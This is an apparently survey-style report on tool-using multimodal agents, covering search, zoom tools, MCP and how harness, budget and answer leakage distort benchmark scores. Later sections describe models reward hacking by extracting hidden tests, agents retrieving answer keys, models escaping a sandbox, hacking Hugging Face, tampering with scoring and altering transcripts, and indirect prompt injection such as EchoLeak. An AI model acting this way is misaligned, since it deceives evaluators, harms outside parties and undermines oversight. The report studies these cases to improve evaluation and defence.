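Web search can return external knowledge, so it should be easier to argue that a model uses the results. According to *SearchEyes* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools scored no more than 40 per cent on MMSearch and no more than 10 per cent on VDR, a harder search benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested without search scored zero on the VisSearch-Bench tasks that involve distinguishing things that look nearly the same.

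When tool-free accuracy is zero, tools can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so call harm and schema harm are also zero. Any correct answer given with tools is then a call gain or a schema gain. If an agent searches and correctly answers one of these hard questions, it almost certainly used something it found.

It is less clear which result an agent used, because it might open ten pages and five pictures and take the answer from a single caption. When Hou and colleagues removed image search from agents on InterLV-Search, performance dropped significantly on the level where agents search a closed collection and images provide the key links. The drop shows that access to image search mattered. Hou and colleagues also had a language model read the trajectories and judge whether an image had guided later searches. This method has the same weakness as reading what DeepEyes wrote about the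 glove, because a trajectory can mention an image that didn't affect the next step.

A closer equivalent of the random crop would be to return the results of a different search query. Wang and colleagues suggest similar swaps for other tools, such as returning text from another part of the page when a model asks for text recognition. The experiments with false passages described earlier are similar, and they show that retrieved text can override what a model remembers. But they used single prompts, and an agent that received irrelevant pages would probably search again, just as Mini-o3 cropped again. A search test would therefore also have to force an answer when the agent reaches its search limit. Otherwise, an agent that failed because it ran out of searches would look like one that depended on the missing page.

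## Why developers are moving to tool-using systems

Developers keep building systems around tools, even though some models score no higher with their tools than without them. There are at least six possible reasons. Several apply to operating software or searching but not to cropping images, so evidence about one kind of tool may not hold for another.

### Knowledge that isn't in the weights

People ask about things that a model's weights don't contain. If retraining can't add those things in time, the model has to look them up.

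The search experiments described earlier are good evidence that the knowledge stored in a model's weights isn't enough. Without tools, strong models failed most questions on hard benchmarks, and training made ModalSearcher better at searching but added hardly any stored knowledge. The need for tools is even clearer with private information. A model that helps someone prepare for a meeting needs their calendar and recent emails, which aren't in any public training data.

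Larger and more recently trained models recall more, but their knowledge still goes out of date. If a developer released a new model every month, using training data that ended two months before release, the latest model's knowledge would always be two to three months old. That is recent enough for a question about a church's architect but not for tonight's ticket prices. The argument for relying on a larger model instead of tools is stronger for obscure facts, because the model may have learned them and search often fails on them too, but it doesn't apply to private information.

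### Detail that needs a second look

If the encoder loses a small detail that a question depends on, the model needs to look at the image again. But zooming in also removes the surroundings and spreads the same pixels over more tokens, so better results from zooming don't prove that the model never received the detail.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. They collected 2,753 cases where an open model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after a zoom on the right region. They then tried less demanding ways to look at the same region again, such as reusing the tokens the model already had or enlarging the shrunken copy instead of going back to the original.

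Ge and colleagues first showed models an image with one-seventeenth of the original's pixels. Enlarging the correct region of this shrunken copy fixed 47 to 73 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, while enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3 per cent and reusing the existing tokens fixed 4 to 19 per cent. The models needed new pixels from the original for 23 to 50 per cent of the failures, but for only 12 to 23 per cent when the first image had a quarter of the original's pixels. In most cases, then, the detail had reached the model, but in too few tokens for it to read. Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region, which an agent would have to find for itself.

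This leaves room for an objection. If the detail is already in the image the model received, training might teach the model to read it without a second look. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, tried this with a method they call Region-to-Image Distillation:

1. A detection system proposes boxes around objects, and the researchers cut out the small ones, such as those covering less than a tenth of the image.
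2. Large models see only the enlarged crop. They write questions about it and answer each one several times, and a question is kept only if the answers largely agree.
3. The question goes back to the full image, with a box drawn around the region so that "What colour is the label?" refers to the right label. A smaller model filters out the easy questions.
4. The model being trained practises on the full images through reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer.

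At test time, the model gets neither the box nor the crop. Wei and colleagues made 74,000 examples this way and call the resulting models ZwZ. The table gives average accuracy (%) on V\*, two versions of HR-Bench and the English part of MME-RealWorld. The averages for Qwen3-VL-235B and for the model trained on Thyme's questions are calculated from the study's separate scores.

| System | Tools at test time | Average accuracy |
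|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 79.1 |
| SenseNova-MARS-8B | Yes | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on Thyme's questions | No | 80.9 |
| ZwZ-8B | No | 81.9 |

ZwZ-8B beat its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with tools by 2.8 points and was about ten times as fast as the tool-using systems. The comparison favours ZwZ-8B, because the tool-using Qwen3-VL-8B had no extra training. It also isn't clear how much the distillation contributed, because ordinary reinforcement learning on Thyme's existing questions, also without tools, came within a point of ZwZ-8B. On ZoomBench, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues built, the difference was much larger, at 58.11 to 40.93 per cent, but they wrote its questions with the same procedure as the training data.

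ZoomBench also measures how much models could still gain from a closer look at the right part of an image. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.87 per cent from the full image and 63.08 per cent when given the correct crop. The trained version, ZwZ-8B, scored 58.11 and 73.37, so training reduced the gap from 25 points to 15. Larger models had gaps too, including 23 points for GPT-5.1 and 19 for Gemini 3 Flash. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of cropping on everyday questions, because ZoomBench's questions were written from crops.

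Wei and colleagues encoded every image at full resolution, but they acknowledge that zooming can add information when a system has to shrink the image first. At full resolution, the phone photo described earlier would take about eight times as many tokens as a small copy and one crop. A developer can either use those extra tokens on every photo or start with the small copy and let the model take an extra turn to crop only when it needs to.

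They also propose a rule that a tool is worth calling when its output can't be predicted from the image. Web search meets this condition, but rotating, flipping and depth estimation mostly don't. They therefore expect training to make those tools unnecessary too, though they tested this only for zooming. Depth estimation may be harder for models to learn, since GPT-5 Mini did much worse with its own depth estimates than with a tool's.

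### Answers that a program can check

Visual questions with short, known answers and software tasks with known end states are easy to score automatically. Developers could therefore train models to use tools instead of prompting them to do so, and this training clearly improved agents such as SenseNova-MARS.

But the same checkable answers can train a model that uses no tools, as ZwZ did. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which training with text reasoning alone did about as well as training with image tools on the same questions. Checkable answers let developers train agents, but they don't explain why developers would prefer an agent to a better model without tools.

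The argument is stronger for computer use, where a model must act to reach the end state. But long tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0 need many separate checks, so a shortage of good practice tasks could slow this kind of training.

### Software that only has a screen

A customer may pay for an agent to file an expense claim rather than explain how to file one. If the program has no programming interface, the agent has to operate it through the screen. Shrivastava writes in *Here's how screenshots are becoming AI's window into your computers* that many business systems, older desktop programs and government portals have no modern interface or expose only some of their functions. Building a separate connection for each would take a lot of work, while one model that reads screens could in principle use them all.

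Large companies are using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

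The survey is weak evidence for this argument because it counts agents of every kind. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where an agent can do much of its work through text and code. The figures also measure use, so they don't show whether customers are paying for completed tasks.

It is also unclear whether the agents are making money. The share of respondents who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI stayed at 37 per cent. That question covered all uses of AI, so agents could be profitable in some firms without changing the total. About one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said the same of agents. Michael Chui of McKinsey notes that the price per token has fallen but the number of tokens used has risen even faster.

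The argument also gets weaker when software owners give agents a more direct connection, which many now do through a shared standard.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic released it that November, arguing that AI systems were hard to connect because every new data source needed its own custom link. In the first working version, the Claude desktop app ran each connected program on the user's computer (Willison, 2024). Support for remote connections followed in March 2025.

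The standard makes tools easier to connect because each side has to support it only once. In an idealised calculation from @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, connecting $n$ AI models to $m$ services takes $n \times m$ pieces of software without a standard and $n + m$ with one. Five models and 20 services would therefore need 25 pieces instead of 100.

MCP puts the tools in a separate program called a server. A ticket site, for example, could run a server with a tool that finds concerts. The AI application gets a list of tools from the server and gives their descriptions to the model. When the model calls one, the application sends a message in the format shown on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026):

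```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_concerts",
            "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "month": "June"}}}
```

The real message also identifies the application. The server runs the tool and sends back the result, which becomes the model's next observation.

Before July 2026, some servers had to store records of earlier requests, so a busy service had to keep sending each user to the same machine or share the records between machines. A redesign that month put everything needed to process a request into the request itself, so any available machine can handle it. If a task has several steps, such as adding tickets to a basket, the server can return an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in the next call.

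Developers have adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, when the company gave the standard to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported it. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of the software for building MCP connections rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later.

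Tool calls measure use better than downloads, which overstate it because automated systems can download the same package many times. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation doesn't give the number of calls, and OpenAI was expanding its support for MCP at the time, so part of the rise may reflect a low starting point.

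It is harder to show that MCP caused the move to tools. Systems such as MM-ReAct were calling tools in 2023, before MCP existed, and a crop tool inside the harness doesn't need a shared standard. Companies may have adopted MCP because they already wanted agents.

Some companies also found MCP a poor fit. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that in March 2026 the technology chief of Perplexity, an AI search company, said the company was replacing MCP internally with ordinary programming interfaces. That same month, the internet company Cloudflare published a critique of MCP's design for large-scale agents. The July redesign may have addressed some of this criticism, since Cloudflare supported the new version from its first day.

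Google's new rules could push more agents towards MCP. From 1 February 2027, agents will have to use Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool to reach services such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* describes a softer limit, under which agents can keep using the older interfaces but get only the free quota. For the MCP servers, that quota is 5,000 requests a day for each project and service.

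Heavier users will start paying in April. The price will be 10 to 50 cents per 1,000 requests, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If an agent made 100 requests for one task, they would cost at most 5 cents. GPT-5.5 cost about 25 dollars per task on OSWorld 2.0, so running the model is likely to remain the main expense.

An agent that can reach a calendar through MCP doesn't need screenshots of it. The same is becoming true of some highly visual software, as the 3D program Blender and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio now have MCP servers. But an organisation that never built a programming interface for its old records system may not build an MCP server either. Agents will probably rely on screenshots longest in software like that.

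### Small models with tools

Tools could also let a developer replace a large model with a smaller one. The switch is worthwhile only if the smaller model is about as accurate and the whole run costs less.

There is good evidence that a smaller model with tools can be as accurate as a larger one without them. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system beat a much larger model that had no documents to search. In the table above, SenseNova-MARS-8B with tools scores almost the same as Qwen3-VL-235B without them.

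The evidence on running costs is much weaker. Measurements by Wei and colleagues suggest that a tool-using 8B model takes about ten times as long per question as a similar model answering in one pass. Qwen3-VL-235B uses only about 22 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs roughly three times as much computation per token as an 8B model. If time rose in proportion to computation, the large model answering in one pass would finish before the small model using tools. Real speeds also depend on the hardware and the length of the answer. The small model has a clearer advantage in memory, because the large one has to keep all 235 billion weights loaded.

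Larger models can use tools too, and the largest SenseNova-MARS model beat the smallest on MMSearch. Tools help a small model catch up with a large one only if the large one doesn't use them.

### Which reasons have the best evidence

The best-supported reason for moving to tool-using systems is that models lack knowledge that retraining can't give them, such as today's prices or the contents of a user's email. The second is that checkable answers clearly made it possible to train better agents, although they also improve models that don't use tools. The third is the need to look at an image again, which is strong when the system has to shrink the image but much weaker at full resolution.

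Screen-only software ranks fourth. It is a convincing reason to build computer-use agents, but the adoption figures don't separate them from other agents. MCP ranks fifth because its growth could be a result of the shift. The claim that small models with tools save money ranks last because the comparison that supports their accuracy doesn't report their cost.

If models are learning to do without the zoom tool, the accuracy they gain from it should shrink with each generation at the same image resolution. Fewer calls alone wouldn't show this, because models can stop using a tool they still need. For search, the best test would be questions about events after training ended. A model without tools can only guess at those, so a high score would probably mean the questions were too easy.

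Possible signs of a slowdown are that the share of large firms scaling agents stops rising, more firms limit their use of agents because of cost, or the number of tool calls falls even while downloads keep growing. A move from screenshots to MCP would leave fewer tasks that need a model that can process images, but it would not count as a slowdown in tool use.

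## What a score obtained with tools measures

When a model uses tools, its benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the harness, the quality of the tools and the budget, meaning how much time, text and money the testers allowed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) adds that the score also depends on which questions the testers chose and whether the system could get the answers without using the ability being tested.

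Let $S(m, h, t, b)$ be the score of model $m$ with harness $h$, tools $t$ and budget $b$. A new model $m'$ deserves credit for the difference

$$\Delta = S(m', h, t, b) - S(m, h, t, b),$$

in which only the model changes. Many published comparisons change several things at once. Even when they don't, $\Delta$ can be large with one harness or search engine and small, or negative, with another.

### One model on two harnesses

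In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. The benchmark clearly shows how much a harness can matter, though it doesn't test vision, because the model receives each frame as text.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. According to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history. The table gives scores (%) on the same games and total costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

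| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter.

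OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation, based on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its findings.

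ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Reporting both seems right, though a shared interface may favor some models. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a model trained without that feature.

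OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many news reports compared this with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness, which is still a large improvement.

Tools also make it harder to compare models with people. In one set-up, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and Astra wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. The people tested for the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

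Readers often can't tell what budget a score required. In an audit of model releases and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of documents reported it. The figure is rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed about when an item applied, but it stayed below a quarter in every group of documents. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form for each score that records the budget, the kinds of question tested, the precautions against leaked answers and whether the testers had generated fresh versions of the questions. Evaluators may enter "unknown", which seems sensible because those who can't see a model's training data would otherwise have to guess or leave the field blank.

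### When a model breaks the rules of the test

The score also depends on how the testers treat answers that the model got by cheating. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had to decide this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can run.

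METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 10 hours, the model should complete 20 per cent of tasks that take a person 40 hours. Suppose counting the cheated attempts as successes raises that share to 60 per cent. A curve with the same $\beta$ through the new point has a horizon of 60 hours. A few long tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon a great deal.

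METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, though it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

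Counting a cheated attempt as a failure probably understates ability, because the model might have solved the task if the exploit hadn't been available. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why the estimate's upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

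METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Repairing the environment and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate, provided the model didn't find another exploit.

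### Finding the answers on the web

A search agent can find the answers to its test through an ordinary web search. Suppose a benchmark includes the question about the concert photo, and someone has uploaded the benchmark to a public site with the opening band's name beside the question. An agent that searches for the question's wording may find that page instead of a review of the concert. A reverse image search of the photo could also find it.

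*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave an early measurement of how often search agents retrieve the test they are taking. Three agents from Perplexity attempted Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions. For about 3.4 per cent of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked answer and switched.

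When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test is only

$$0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

The rate is small, but it can change the order of two leading models. It also covers only one website. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in their trials, so the rate depends heavily on the search tool.

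Later measurements found much higher rates on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, many of which come from exams that revision sites and forums have copied. They distinguished three kinds of leak:

- The search returns a site that probably hosts the benchmark.
- The agent opens a page that contains the wording or source of the question but no answer.
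- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer.

On MedMCQA, the main agent found leaked answers to 24 per cent of the questions. It got about 95 per cent of those right, compared with 85 per cent of the rest. If it would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, the leaks added about 2.4 percentage points to its overall score. The true effect may be larger, because an agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to find a leaked answer.

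Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate a score by up to 4 per cent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's total score of 24.8 per cent and the 20.8 per cent it scored on questions where no suspicious site appeared. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

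A high leak rate doesn't always raise the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, another of the medical sets. Yet it scored 97 per cent without search and 99 per cent with it, so the leaks could have added very little. The leaks still make the 99 per cent a poor measure of how well the system researches medical questions.

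An agent may also recognise that a question comes from a test and look for the answer key. Its developer can search the records of the run for signs of this, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" by the version with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

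For the single-agent version, the check found three more cases, which Anthropic marked wrong without a second run. This lowered the score by the same amount, but the marking may have been too strict. If the single agent had answered correctly on a second run as often as the group did, about two of its three answers would still have counted. For both versions, the known leaks had little effect on the total, though the correction covers only the leaks the check detected.

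Blocking known sites can't catch every copy, and restricting searches to older pages isn't reliable either. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested date filters on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Although the filters should have hidden everything published after the cut-off date, the search results directly revealed the answer to 41 per cent of the questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo.

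A model then made forecasts, which were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. The model scored 0.10 with the leaking pages but 0.24 without leaks. Someone who trusted the date filter would therefore have thought the model a good forecaster, when without leaks it did hardly better than always forecasting 50 per cent.

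Keeping the questions private prevents a model from training on them, but scores can still be contaminated in other ways, as Angulo and colleagues point out. The model may have trained on the article a question was based on, on later news that settled it, or on thousands of questions with the same structure. An agent can also find a private question during a run if someone has posted it online. A benchmark's makers therefore can't guarantee that every future score will be uncontaminated, and evaluators have to check the pages each agent opened. Many commercial systems make this difficult because they return only a summary and a list of sources.

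### Searching a fixed collection

Researchers can prevent live leaks by replacing the web with a fixed collection of pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for missing pages. The final benchmark kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

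An agent would find the right pages too easily if the collection contained nothing else, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and added the results. The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has six documents with supporting evidence and 76 distractors.

Because the collection is fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search engine and leave everything else the same. BM25, a traditional method, ranks pages by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares vectors, like the retrieval system described earlier. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of six models answered correctly.

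| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with Qwen3-Embedding-8B than with BM25, the weaker search engine, and made slightly fewer searches. With Google's live search, it scored 59.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but lost to both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These results are strong evidence that a ranking of models can depend on the search engine they share, but they are little help in judging today's leaders because the models are from 2025.

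Small choices about what a tool returns also affected the score. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each page. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents as well, its score with the better search engine rose from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent. When they skipped the search and gave it all the supporting documents, it scored 93.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 therefore failed mostly because it did not get the right text, rather than because it could not use it.

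Even when the search collection is fixed, a score can still reflect what the model learned in training. GPT-5 answered a quarter of the questions without searching. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on BrowseComp, though strong general knowledge could also explain some of those answers.

This control makes tests less realistic. BrowseComp-Plus mainly tests text, so it leaves out interactive pages and most of the pictures, videos and complex layouts that a vision-language model might need. A fixed collection can include pictures, as one level of InterLV-Search does, but it can't contain current information such as today's ticket prices. It also can't reproduce a search through billions of pages, most of them unrelated to any question in the test.

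BrowseComp-Plus may also favour some systems, because o3 proposed the first set of pages and the evidence may lean towards pages that o3 finds easily. *UniACE* (2026) reports trying to recover the questions that BrowseComp-Plus had dropped from BrowseComp, in many cases because the original pages had disappeared. It used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to find replacements, which could introduce a similar bias. However, live tests are hard to repeat because pages disappear, so a model tested next year may face a harder version of the same question.

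Newer collections address some of these problems. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token body of web text built independently of the benchmark. It keeps a question only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers all find support for every step. Using independent text makes the search more natural, but the filter selects questions that ClimbMix covers.

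### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A fixed collection controls what an agent can find but not how it reaches its answer. An agent might crop the wrong part of the concert photo, search for the wrong tour and still name the right band because that band often opens for the singer. A test that scores only the final answer would give the agent full credit.

*Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's steps. Its 418 tasks cover six subject areas and have more than 2,000 checkpoints, which annotators wrote after working out a reference solution to each task. At Level 1, one operation such as a crop or rotation reveals the answer. Level 2 combines a few image operations with web search. At Level 3, the agent has to form a guess, test it and go back and forth between the image and the web.

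The checkpoints fall into two sets. The V-axis checks whether the agent used its image tools correctly and whether the resulting image shows the evidence. For the concert photo, the crop would have to contain the tour's name. The S-axis checks the search strategy, what the search retrieved and the intermediate answers, such as the hall and the date. A separate "overthinking" measure compares the agent's effort with the human solution, so it should show when an agent makes a dozen calls where a person needed three.

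Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall accuracy on *Agentic-MME*, at 56.3 per cent. On Level 3, whose tasks most resemble a real investigation, it scored 23.0 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 33.3 per cent according to the project page. Newer models may do better.

Checkpoints help a developer locate a problem. If an agent usually crops the image well but then searches badly, better cropping won't help much. Partial credit on long computer tasks also helps locate problems, but with checkpoints a developer can examine the evidence behind a step that appears to have succeeded.

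This kind of marking can penalise legitimate shortcuts. An agent that recognises the tour from the lighting doesn't need to read the banner, but would lose marks for skipping the crop. A checkpoint can confirm that a crop shows the right sign, but not that the model based its answer on it. Establishing that requires a test like replacing the crop with a random one. The checking also takes a lot of human work. Wei and colleagues report an average of more than 10 person-hours of annotation per task, or over 4,000 hours in all.

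### Testing for dangerous abilities

Safety testers often want to know the most a system could do, because someone who wants to misuse it will look for the best harness and tools. A test without tools can badly understate what the system could do. For example, a model that can identify only the region where a private photo was taken may find the street once it has image search.

A weak harness can mislead testers in the same way. If a developer's safety rules depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, a harness that discards the model's reasoning, as the official ARC-AGI-3 one did, could keep a dangerous model's score below it. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

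But live tools can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of cyber skills, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed. Angulo and colleagues describe how the models escaped from their sandbox and combined several exploits to break into Hugging Face's systems. The benchmark tested hacking rather than vision, and its tasks called for the same skills that made the escape possible. The incident shows that cutting a sandbox off from the internet doesn't always contain the models inside it, though a single case under those conditions can't show how often agents would escape elsewhere.

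The incident also involved several of the problems described above. OpenAI first reported that the break-in had reached an answer key, while independent investigators found that the attack targeted the test's scoring program. According to both accounts, the models had also worked out each task's answer by another route during the run. Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should record separately whether a model found an answer, tampered with the scoring or escaped from the sandbox. The distinction matters because a better scoring program would not stop an escape.

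Testers usually detect a leaked answer by reading the agent's transcript afterwards, but this is much less reliable if the agent has escaped its sandbox. The investigation found that the transcripts in this case had been altered. Testers therefore need records that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on a separate machine. They also can't rely on a prompt that tells the agent to stay inside the sandbox, because they are partly testing whether it obeys.

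Testers of computer-use agents can avoid much of the danger by building copies of real services, like the mock bank site in OSWorld 2.0. An agent that buys the wrong ticket on a copy spends no real money. But a copy, like a fixed collection of web pages, leaves out much of what makes the real site difficult, and an agent may behave differently if it notices that the site is fake. For tasks that only require reading, testers could give the agent access to the live web through a gateway that blocks form submissions and logins. This would prevent most accidental purchases and messages, but an agent skilled at finding exploits might still get past the gateway, so tests of such agents need the strictest isolation.

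## Hostile content in images and web pages

Suppose an agent is buying a ticket for the singer's next concert, and a stranger has posted a comment on the ticket site telling AI agents to add a VIP pass to the basket. The comment is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent adds the pass. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to place content where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record.

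Injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, the user tries to talk the model out of its own safety rules, whereas an injection comes from someone else and usually harms the user. Misinformation is a false claim rather than an instruction. If a comment on a web page falsely says the cheap seats have sold out and the agent buys an expensive one, the agent is still following the user's instructions, but with bad information.

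An agent can also add the VIP pass by mistake. To tell a mistake from an injection, testers have to run the same task without the planted text. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five smartphone agents on ten apps and found all five vulnerable. It did not include this comparison, so some of the failures it counted may have been ordinary errors in reading the screen.

Attackers have started to use injections outside the laboratory. IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025. Copilot could follow instructions hidden in an email when the user asked for a summary of incoming mail. The article also reports that Google found a 32 per cent increase in malicious content in public web archives between November 2025 and February 2026, though this figure doesn't measure how often agents followed it.

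### Instructions and data in one stream

A vision-language model receives commands and data in a single sequence, its history. The user's request, the ticket prices and the stranger's comment all arrive there, and the same weights process them all. A well-written database program, by contrast, passes commands and data through separate channels, so a customer who registers under the name "delete all records" does no damage.

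Harnesses mark which parts of the history came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to prioritize the user's words. But the markers are just more input that the model has learned to respond to, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a tool's output from changing the model's next action.

Blocking all such influence would also make the agent useless, because web pages contain many instructions it needs to follow, such as "choose a seat to continue". The model has to identify which instructions serve the user's task, and it can get this wrong.

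### What pictures add

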